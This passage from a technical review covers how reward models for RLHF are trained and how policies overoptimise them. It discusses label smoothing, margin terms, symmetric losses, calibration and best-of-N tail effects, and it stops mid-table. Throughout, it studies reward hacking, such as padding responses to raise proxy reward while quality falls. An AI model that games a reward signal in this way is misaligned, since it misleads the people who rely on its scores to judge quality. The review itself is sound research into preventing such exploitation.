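With a margin term of *m*, a pair with a predicted gap of *m* has the same loss as a pair with equal scores has without the term. Meta used this method for Llama 2 in 2023. *Beyond Binary Preferences* lists one set of values that Meta tried: 3 for responses that annotators called significantly better, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for negligibly better. In the earlier example of a single clean pair, the predicted gap after 100 steps is 7.6 with a margin term of 3, compared with 4.6 without one.

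The table compares the losses for a pair whose better response always wins before any flips, given unlimited data.

| Loss | Gap with no labels flipped | Gap with 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | grows without limit | 2.2 |
| Label smoothing, s = 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Corrected for 10% flips | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| Margin term of 3 | grows without limit | 5.1 |

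Margin terms have an advantage on clean data because they supply information that perfectly consistent labels lack, namely how much better one response is than the other. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta found the term could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easy to tell apart. This accuracy gain doesn't show how the reward model holds up under optimisation.

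### Why equal smoothing can leave a cue in place

Smoothing every label by the same amount limits confidence, but it gives no information about which features the reward model should rely on. The earlier two-feature model, with weight *a* on quality and weight *b* on length, shows why. As before, all labels are correct, and the better response is one unit longer in 90% of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. This time, half the pairs have a quality gap of 1 and half a gap of 3, regardless of length.

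With s = 0.1, the loss is lowest when every pair has a predicted gap of 2.2. A weight on quality alone can't produce that gap for every pair, because a weight that gives 2.2 on the easier pairs gives only 0.73 on the harder ones. Since the better response is usually longer, putting some weight on length brings most of the hard pairs closer to the target. Training settles at *a* = 0.78 and *b* = 0.62, so a unit of padding that lowers quality by 0.2 still raises the proxy reward by 0.46.

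Without smoothing, only the quality weight keeps growing, so padding would eventually stop raising the reward if training ran long enough. Smoothing holds that weight down, so padding keeps raising the reward however long training runs. Stronger smoothing increases the reliance on length. The length weight is 0.8 times the quality weight at *s* = 0.1, and the ratio approaches 1.1 as *s* approaches one half.

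If every pair had the same quality gap, smoothing all labels equally would remove the length weight. When the gaps differ, the labels need to differ too. Soft labels equal to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, 73% for a quality gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3, would remove the length weight, just as Bradley-Terry annotators do. In practice, it is hard to tell how large each quality gap is.

### Preference strength from ten reward models

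One approach is to estimate the gaps with reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same pairs from HH-RLHF, each in a different random order. They defined a pair's preference strength as its predicted gap averaged over the ten models. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, which means that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, with a strength of −5.86, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the reply labelled as better is "That's a tough one", while the rejected reply is a paragraph of sensible advice.

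As a check on these estimates, GPT-4 labeled the validation pairs. It agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% where strength was near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest. Strength is therefore a reasonable guide to which labels are wrong.

They then sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two performed at about chance. Reversing the labels in the bottom 20% made those pairs useful, so most of them were probably mislabeled. The models trained on the other six groups all did better than chance, but the one trained on the top 10% was not the best.

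On that top group, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. Label smoothing kept the training loss from collapsing and clearly improved performance. A margin term alone helped only a little, but combining it with label smoothing worked particularly well. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on these pairs learns surface patterns. The ten original models also disagreed more about the size of the gap on the strongest pairs than on those in the middle.

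This is early direct evidence that easy pairs cause overfitting, but "easy" here means that the ten reward models gave the pair a high preference strength. If all ten had learned to favour long answers, pairs with a large difference in length would have a high strength even when the quality gap was small. The top group therefore probably contains unusually many pairs that a model can solve using a cue such as length. It also has cleaner labels than the other groups, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of clean and easy pairs.

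Part of the rise in validation loss may come from overconfidence alone. Doubling all the scores roughly doubles the loss on a badly misranked pair without changing accuracy. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained on progressively larger shares of the data, starting with the strongest pairs. As long as these shares excluded the wrongly labelled pairs, validation accuracy did not fall with longer training. Larger scores would explain why loss rose while accuracy held steady, but not why the top group was less useful than some of the others.

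### Training a policy without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues did not optimise a policy against a reward model trained only on the strongest pairs. They did train policies against reward models that had used the whole dataset, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and no KL penalty. Besides the standard reward model, they tested four variants:

- reversing the labels that looked wrong;
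- adding a margin term equal to each pair's strength;
- doing both;
- smoothing the labels of pairs with negative strength and adding the margin term.

KL divergence rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely with the standard reward model and the one that had only a margin term. It rose steadily with the three that corrected or softened suspect labels, and the policy's text remained more stable. Reversing the lowest 10% of labels also made the reward model confident sooner, with predicted probabilities clustering near 0 and 1 by about step 5,000, compared with step 10,000 for the standard model.

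Cleaner labels therefore produced extreme confidence earlier and made policy training more stable. This counts against the simplest version of the overconfidence argument, that more confidence always means more exploitation. The margin-only result suggests that wider gaps do not make up for wrong labels left in the data.

A policy with stable KL divergence can still drift steadily towards worse responses. GPT-4 judged the final policies on 100 prompts for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. All four variants improved responses significantly on the harmful prompts and less on the helpful prompts. Wang and colleagues did not track gold reward during training, so they can't say whether it peaked or whether cleaner labels delayed the peak.

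A later paper by much the same team, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), turns strength directly into a soft label. It sets the probability that the labelled response is better to σ(strength), so the loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted gap equals the strength. The pair about studying gets a soft label of 0.3%, which nearly reverses the original label. A pair with a strength of 0.0027 gets 50.1%, which is practically a tie. The strongest example, with a strength of 9.16, gets 99.99%, so the method hardly softens the easiest pairs.

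These labels vary from pair to pair, as the two-feature example requires, but they follow the estimated gap instead of the true one. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models, so if all ten models favor longer responses, the new model learns to favor them too.

### Labels that soften during training

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses the reward model to soften its own labels as it trains. The paper's motivating example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two options. The single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third option. If it does, no other label offsets it, so training to convergence drives that option's estimated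 reward to infinity. A policy optimised hard enough against this reward model then always chooses the third option and gets a true reward of 0.

The damage in this example requires a wrong label. If the one rare comparison were labeled correctly, the third option's reward would still diverge, but to minus infinity, and the policy would choose the best option. Most preference data for language models has one label per pair, like that comparison.

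Iterative data smoothing starts with ordinary labels. After each epoch, or pass through the data, it mixes every label *y* with the model's current prediction:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,y + \eta\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

The language-model experiments used η = 0.7. If the model gives a labelled winner a 51% chance after each of the first two epochs, the label falls from 1 to 0.66 and then to 0.55. The model therefore never becomes confident about comparisons it learns slowly. For frequent comparisons, the reward gap quickly approaches the correct value, before the labels have changed much.

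This depends on stopping in time. Zhu and colleagues proved that when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the process can settle only when all rewards are equal. If the labels are perfectly consistent, however, their equations imply that the label falls and the predicted gap rises until they agree. The gap settles at 1.6 if rewards respond ten times as fast as labels, and at 3.4 if they respond a hundred times as fast. The method therefore caps confidence on clean labels.

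Zhu and colleagues measured gold reward as optimisation continued, which most work on modified losses does not do. They labelled pairs from HH-RLHF by sampling from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters with and without label smoothing, and kept the version of each with the lowest validation loss. They then used PPO to optimise a 125-million-parameter policy, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001.

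Gold reward started to decline within a few thousand steps with the standard proxies but kept growing with the smoothed ones. The difference was also large on a summarisation dataset where smoothing had changed the proxy's loss and accuracy only slightly, so validation accuracy would have been a poor guide to which proxy was safer.

This is good evidence that limiting confidence can reduce exploitation when some labels are wrong. It doesn't test whether clean data makes reward models more exploitable, because none of the proxies were trained on error-free labels. Smoothing also tends to make the scores smaller, so it may only have postponed some of the decline.

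### Losses that discount implausible labels

Symmetric losses reduce the influence of wrong labels without estimating how common they are. A loss ℓ is symmetric if

$$\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta)=K$$

for some constant *K*. With a flip rate of ε, the average loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon K.$$

Under some losses, such as the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-\Delta)$, flipped labels scale the loss down and add a constant, but they don't change which reward model minimises it. If the response labelled worse scores 3 higher than the other, the gradient of the sigmoid loss with respect to the scores is about a twentieth of the logistic loss's. A label that strongly contradicts what the model has already learned therefore has little effect under the sigmoid loss.

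Even when annotators disagree, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the reward gap between two responses widens in the majority's favour, so it does not limit the reward model's confidence. With the same disagreement, the logistic loss is lowest at a finite gap. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves that symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid, preserve the order of responses but can't recover the size of the reward differences. The ramp loss is also symmetric, so it can't recover those sizes either, but it does limit confidence because it stops falling once the gap reaches 1.

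The first experiment tested accuracy on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 20% of labels flipped, a network trained with the logistic loss ranked 73.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 85.6% for the sigmoid loss and 86.8% for the ramp loss. The second experiment used each loss in DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on UltraFeedback.

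| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Ramp loss | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

Neither smoothing nor noise correction helped in this experiment, although they move the gap in opposite directions. The sigmoid loss did best, even without added label flips. That may be because the original data already contained errors, but changing the loss also changes how far the policy moves in one epoch. All runs used β = 0.1, and the experiment measured only the quality of the final policies, so it shows that symmetric losses tolerate wrong labels but not whether they delay overoptimization.

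### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators can also provide information about the size of the quality gap. Numerical ratings do this, but people use rating scales inconsistently. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask which of two preference pairs shows the clearer preference. If response A beats B by more than C beats D, the loss on the stronger pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_{CD}).$$

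The weaker pair's predicted gap serves as the stronger pair's margin term, and training treats it as fixed so that the model can't lower the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair. The first version was unstable because the margin terms had no upper limit, so the researchers kept them between 0 and 10 and computed them with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

They used this loss in DPO on UltraFeedback, using its numerical scores to determine which pairs had the larger gap. One version compared every pair with two that had smaller gaps, so every pair appeared equally often as the one with the larger gap. The other drew comparisons at random, which gave more weight to easy pairs. They used a larger reward model, UltraRM, to measure how often each 3-billion-parameter policy beat one trained with standard DPO.

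| Margin term | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard DPO) | 71.2% | – |
| 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| The difference in UltraFeedback scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| From comparisons, all pairs equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| From comparisons, drawn at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The version with by far the highest accuracy ranked more of the hard pairs correctly but did worse on the easy ones, and it did not produce the best policy. Giving more weight to easy pairs lowered accuracy but improved the responses, the opposite of what we would expect if easy pairs made reward models more exploitable. However, UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it may share some of the policies' mistaken preferences.

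Chittepu and colleagues recorded win rates and KL divergence during training, but they used only β = 0.1 and did not systematically increase optimisation. A second epoch lowered the win rate from 61.3% to 56.1% when the margins came from UltraFeedback's score differences, but raised it from 54.9% to 57.6% when the margin was fixed at 1. They did not run a second epoch with margins from comparisons. The win rates measure response quality directly, but they don't establish which policy would decline first.

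### Learning what each grade means

Many datasets contain grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Llama 2's margin terms require a developer to decide how large a gap each grade stands for. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead learns the thresholds that divide predicted gaps into grades while training the reward model. If "better" covers gaps between 1 and 3, for example, the loss on a pair with that grade is lowest at a gap of 2. A gap above 2 raises the loss, even though it favours the right response.

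Graded labels can therefore keep the gap small on clean hard pairs, which ordinary clean labels can't do. But the highest grade has no upper threshold, so the gap on the easiest pairs can still grow. The thresholds can grow too, because if every pair falls within its correct range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same factor above 1 lowers the loss further. The method penalizes large thresholds to prevent this, but a flexible network could still widen the gaps on pairs with the highest grade.

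On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with learned thresholds misranked 282 pairs, compared with 433 for a standard model. In the misranked pairs, the wrong response scored an average of 0.50 higher, compared with 3.83 for the standard model. The paper presents these smaller errors as safer for reinforcement learning. The model with thresholds does rank more pairs correctly, but its errors could be smaller partly because its scores span a narrower range, which would not correct any misranked pair.

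The results are less encouraging on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the worse response. The table gives accuracy for three ways of using the grades, across two training datasets and three base models.

| Dataset and base model | Margin terms | Soft labels set by grade | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 36.3% | 22.5% | 48.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 31.7% | 26.5% | 40.6% |
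| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 39.2% | 34.9% | 39.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 39.0% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 41.4% | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 38.6% | 31.8% | 35.7% |

Learned thresholds did best with all three base models on HelpSteer2 and with none on HelpSteer3. Every result is below 50%, so all the reward models still relied heavily on style. Grades measure how much better a response is, but if better responses also tend to have better style, a model can partly predict the grades from style. The experiments measured only accuracy and related properties of the reward models. They did not optimise a policy, which could have shown how much damage the remaining preference for style does.

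## Which kind of calibration predicts exploitation

Noisy and smoothed labels tend to make a reward model's confidence more realistic. But the usual measure of calibration averages over ordinary pairs, while optimisation concentrates on the few responses with the highest scores.

### Average calibration and how to repair it

If a reward model is well calibrated, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. *TUR-DPO* (2026) computes it by sorting *n* predictions into ten equally wide bands of confidence, with $n_m$ predictions in band *m*:

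$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{average confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\bigr|.$$

Suppose a reward model scores 100 test pairs. On 50 of them the predicted gap is 1, and the model ranks 31 correctly. On the other 50 the gap is 3, and it ranks 41 correctly. The table shows the effect of halving every score.

| | Confidence and accuracy, first 50 pairs | Confidence and accuracy, other 50 pairs | ECE | Overall accuracy |
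|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 73%, 62% | 95%, 82% | 0.122 | 72% |
| Halved scores | 62%, 62% | 82%, 82% | 0.002 | 72% |

Halving the scores, a form of temperature scaling, almost eliminates the calibration error without changing any rankings. Best-of-N therefore picks the same response, and in reinforcement learning halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also describes isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can map scores to probabilities with any non-decreasing function. It may create ties, but it can't reverse the order of two responses.

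Better average calibration therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is less exploitable. For instance, Shen and colleagues found lower calibration error after flipping labels, but this may reflect only smaller scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that a new training method cut calibration error on RewardBench from 26.7% to 5.2%. Accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 90.9%, and only that increase shows that the ranking improved.

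Because calibration error is an average, it can also be low when the model misjudges the most dangerous responses. Model A, the invented reward model that gives its top score to padded nonsense, misranks only the 3% of pairs that contain such a response. Even if it were completely confident in the wrong order on all of them, this would add at most 0.03 to its calibration error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the distribution of scores shifts as the policy improves, so the measurement can also go out of date.

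### Why the top of the ranking decides

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each score with its quantile *u*, the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. The best of N samples falls below quantile *u* only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this to study when best-of-N starts to do harm. If Q(u) is the average gold reward of responses at quantile *u*, the expected gold reward of best-of-N is

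$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ shifts towards the highest scores as N grows. The chance that the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores is $1-0.99^N$, which is 4% at N = 4, 47% at N = 64 and almost 100% at N = 1,000. At N = 64, half of all selections are above the 98.9th percentile.

Drawing one more sample changes the result only if the new response outscores the current best. The probability that quantile *u* lies between the two is $u^N(1-u)$, so the expected gain is

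$$V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The weights are never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. They are largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so at large N only the top of the curve matters. Gui and colleagues also proved that V can't have more turning points than Q. With model B, which confuses good responses with poor ones, Q dips in the middle but V rises throughout. With model A, Q drops from 3 to 0 in the top 1%, and V eventually falls too.

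Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim, that V has at most one turning point whatever the shape of Q, can't be true in general. If gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles and in the top 0.001%, and 0 everywhere else, then V is 0.92 at N = 7, 0.01 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 1,000,000. A single peak in V is guaranteed only if Q has a single peak.

A fault confined to the very highest scores has little effect on V when N is small. If two reward models differ only in the top 0.1% of scores, their values of V differ by at most 3% of the range of gold reward at N = 32, but by up to 63% at N = 1,000. A test up to a given N therefore can't rule out a decline at larger N.

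A policy trained with a KL penalty also favors high-scoring responses, but how strongly it favors them depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Khalaf and colleagues compared the best such policy with a version of best-of-N that draws a random number of samples, and found that their KL divergences are within 0.007 of each other when both reach the same average proxy reward. That result assumes scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and covers only responses that the starting policy can already produce.

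### Which errors make gold reward fall

Gui and colleagues next treat the score as gold reward plus a random error, and ask what a very high score implies. Suppose half of a policy's responses are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. A response that scores 5 is either a good one with an error of 4 or a bad one with an error of 5. If an error of 5 is much rarer than an error of 4, the response is almost certainly good. If the two errors are about equally common, the score is little help in telling whether the response is good.

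The table uses their formulas to show, for four kinds of error, what share of responses with a given score are good. The first three kinds have scale 1. In the last row, errors have a standard deviation of 1 on good responses and 2 on bad ones.

| Distribution of errors | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Gold reward as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Gaussian) | 82% | 92% | 99% | almost 100% | keeps rising towards the maximum |
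| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 75% | 68% | 60% | peaks, then returns to the average |
| Normal, but larger on bad responses | 67% | 45% | 2% | almost 0% | ends below random choice |

Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit of error, so beyond a certain point a higher score gives no further information. Heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly, and in the case shown, gold reward peaks at N = 11. Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors mixed into normal ones eventually brings gold reward back to the average, because almost all the extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed errors.

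The last row matters most for preference data because its errors aren't heavy-tailed. Bad responses reach extreme scores more often than good ones because their scores vary more. In general, when errors are normal and their size depends on quality, best-of-N converges on the level of gold reward where the errors are largest.

Simulations matched these predictions. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 for rewards spread evenly over a fixed range, combining each of nine kinds of error with six levels of correlation between score and gold reward. Gold reward clearly fell in 24 of the 54 combinations, all with strongly heavy-tailed errors, and never with normal or Laplace errors. A higher correlation only delayed and softened the fall. For the heaviest-tailed errors, gold reward peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. In separate simulations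 with larger errors on worse responses, gold reward fell in four of six cases, including one where the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Heavy tails or errors that depend on quality

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already proved that heavy tails can also defeat a KL penalty. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Suppose a policy produces responses with a proxy reward above some large *t* with probability *c/t*. This adds about *c* to the average proxy reward, however large *t* is. If the tail is heavy, the starting policy already produces such responses often enough that the KL divergence needed to raise their probability to *c/t* shrinks to zero as *t* grows. A policy can therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely differing from the starting policy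 and being no better than it. The theorem does not show that training finds such policies.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and gold reward has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty can instead raise gold reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. For Starling 7B, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, a very small gain for that much divergence.

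Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it happens because the size of the errors depends on quality. In their example, gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one unit of the average and are zero for all others. The proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet strong selection on the proxy brings gold reward back to the average, because nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre responses.

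### How often the tail fails in practice

Gui and colleagues define tail excess as the average gold reward of the highest-scoring responses minus the average of all responses. A negative value means that the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. In their tests on real models, they use correctness as the gold reward.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Four reward models scored each answer with and without the question. None showed a statistically supported decline when given the question, but one, Tulu-3 8B, failed clearly when given only the answer.

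| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Loss of correctness from best N to N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Question replaced by a placeholder | 69.8% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Question from another problem | 61.3% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point, not significant |

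The missing question can't be the whole cause, because the placeholder version lacked the question too. The answer-only version also presented the answer as a user's message instead of an assistant's, and this unfamiliar format may have contributed to the failure. A bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the failure, because the highest-scoring answers in that version were shorter than the rest and contained fewer equations.

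The second test paired 13 learned reward models with five tasks, for 65 combinations, using public data with 32 responses to each prompt. Tail excess, here measured on the top four responses, was negative in six combinations, all on the Python programming task MBPP+. Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a clear peak in correctness and then a fall, of 5.9 points between N = 2 and N = 32. Three others clearly lowered correctness from the first extra sample, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by N = 32.

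The incorrect programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more often had valid syntax and a written description of the function. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-RM-7B, tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by a Llama model and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

Rank accuracy would have identified nearly the same failures as the tail statistic. Gui and colleagues used half the prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to check whether the limit helped. The tail statistic predicted where the limit would help, with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Rank accuracy reached 0.972, and the difference is well within the uncertainty. The six failing reward models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, so they were poor throughout the range, not just at the top.

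The spread of the top scores predicted exploitation poorly, with an AUC of 0.355. For example, Starling 7B's scores looked light-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' test, but using the model to choose the best of 32 programs lowered correctness by 16.5 points.

These results suggest that very accurate reward models rarely have a bad tail, at least up to N = 32. But 32 responses per prompt are too few to show much about faults in the top 1% of scores.

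### Clean labels and the top of the ranking

Khalaf and colleagues directly tested how label errors affect best-of-N. They used a gold model to label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, then trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels flipped. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Gold reward peaked and then fell with some clean-label proxies, but the pattern was more pronounced with flipped labels.

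This is strong evidence against the idea that label errors protect a policy. Best-of-N doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the flips must have damaged the ranking near the top. They probably did so by making the errors in the scores depend on quality. But the results are curves from individual runs, without a summary of how far the peaks moved. Wrong labels may also harm such small proxies, trained for five passes over the data, more than larger ones. The pairs also came from a single policy, so most were probably hard.

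### What easy pairs leave out

Easy pairs could reduce the reward model's accuracy in the tail in a different way, because they rarely compare two excellent responses. This is an inference, but a rough calculation illustrates the possible effect. On average, one random pair in 10,000 contains two responses from a policy's top 1%, so 100,000 comparisons include about ten. If gold rewards are normally distributed, keeping only pairs that differ by at least one standard deviation retains 48% of all pairs but only about 4% of pairs within the top 1%. The reward model would then get almost no direct information about how to rank the best responses.

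That gap in the data need not lead to exploitation. A reward model that can't tell excellent responses apart might rank them at random, and gold reward would then level off instead of falling. Gold reward falls only if worse responses outscore better ones, for example because the model still gives weight to length. An easy pair can even correct the most serious faults, since padded nonsense and an excellent answer differ greatly in quality, but such nonsense may be too rare in the starting policy's output to appear in any pair.

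The closest test of this inference is in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In its theoretical model, reversing the order of only the best responses makes the policy's win rate collapse as KL divergence grows. A proxy that correctly ranks only the top 10% of responses soon does almost as well as a perfect one.

Their experiments used rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks, instead of a reward model trained on pairs. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a language model then refined it by looking for differences between two responses. Both responses came from either Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a good model, or Gemini 2.5 Pro, a better one. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each set of rubrics and measured how often it beat a stronger model of the same size.

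| Pairs used to refine the rubric | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |

Comparing better responses helped in every domain, although the difference between one good pair and one great pair was tiny on LMArena prompts. Zhang and colleagues also report that better and more diverse responses reduced overoptimization in longer training runs on health and finance. These results support the view that comparisons between excellent responses are valuable. But they can't show whether training a reward model only on easy pairs would make gold reward fall, because the experiment varied the quality of the responses rather than the gap in quality between them. It also used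 a rubric, which is less likely than a trained reward model to pick up irrelevant cues.

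## Selecting pairs by difficulty and ordering them from easy to hard

Labelling and training are expensive, so developers often keep only part of their preference data. Some keep the easy pairs because their labels are more reliable, while others keep the hard pairs because a reward model seems to have little left to learn from the easy ones. Mathematical arguments and experimental results support both choices.

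### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and we want to estimate the reward gap between two responses by comparing them many times. If the better response wins with probability $p$, each comparison contains

$$p(1-p)$$

of Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number. This is 0.25 for two equally good responses and 0.045 for a gap of 3, about 5.5 times less. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 comparisons for equally good responses and 89 for a gap of 3. Annotators nearly always agree on a lopsided pair, so one more verdict adds little. By this measure, hard pairs are the best use of an annotator's time.

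However, a reward model learns weights that apply to every pair, rather than estimating each gap separately. A toy model might score a response by multiplying its quality by a single weight, whose correct value is 1. A comparison with quality gap $g$ then provides $g^2p(1-p)$ of information about that weight.

| Quality gap | Information about the gap | Information about the weight on quality |
|---|---|---|
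| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

Fairly easy pairs are best for learning how much quality matters, while ties and hard pairs are best for learning that a feature such as length should have no weight. A tie contains no information about the quality weight because its two responses are equally good. The most informative quality gap is about 2.4, which makes for a fairly easy pair. If the two responses differ by one unit of length, the information about the length weight is again $p(1-p)$, so one tie gives as much information about it as 5.5 pairs with a quality gap of 3.

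Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for easy pairs because most datasets label each pair only once. Ideally, the loss would weight both possible labels by their probabilities. With a single label that favours the better response, the actual loss differs from the ideal one by $(1-p)\Delta$. They square this error, average it over the dataset and get

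$$\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The bracket is small when $p$ is close to 1 and varies little between pairs, so they recommend pairs with large and consistent gaps.

The derivation doesn't really support that advice. The factor outside the bracket grows as the gaps widen. Splitting the error into two factors also treats $p$ and Δ as independent, although $p$ equals σ(Δ) in the paper's set-up. Without the split, a pair's squared error is $(1-\sigma(\Delta))^2\Delta^2$, which is zero for a tie, largest at a gap of about 1.3 and small for very easy pairs. The exact formula therefore gives a reason to avoid pairs of middling difficulty, not the hardest ones.

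The formula also assumes that the label is always right. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the predicted gaps are correct, the average squared error becomes $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. This is also the expression for a pair's information about the quality weight, so the pairs that add the most noise to the loss are also the most informative about quality.

Both arguments leave out annotators' systematic mistakes, differences that a small model can't detect, and the unfamiliar responses that a policy produces during optimisation.

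### Six ways to measure difficulty

The experiments differ first in how they measure difficulty. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are treated as correct, and use the gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues train an initial reward model on the whole dataset and use the size of the gap it predicts, ignoring which response scores higher.

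*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) measures how far DPO training has shifted a language model's odds towards the preferred response, and calls a pair hard if the shift is small or goes the wrong way. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models with DPO on half the data and measures their loss on the other half.

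*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) generates 200 responses to each prompt, scores them with the reward model ArmoRM, and pairs responses whose scores are a chosen number of standard deviations apart. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures a pair's difficulty by the difference between the numerical ratings that language models gave the two responses when the dataset was built.

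| Study | Measure of difficulty | Model trained | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
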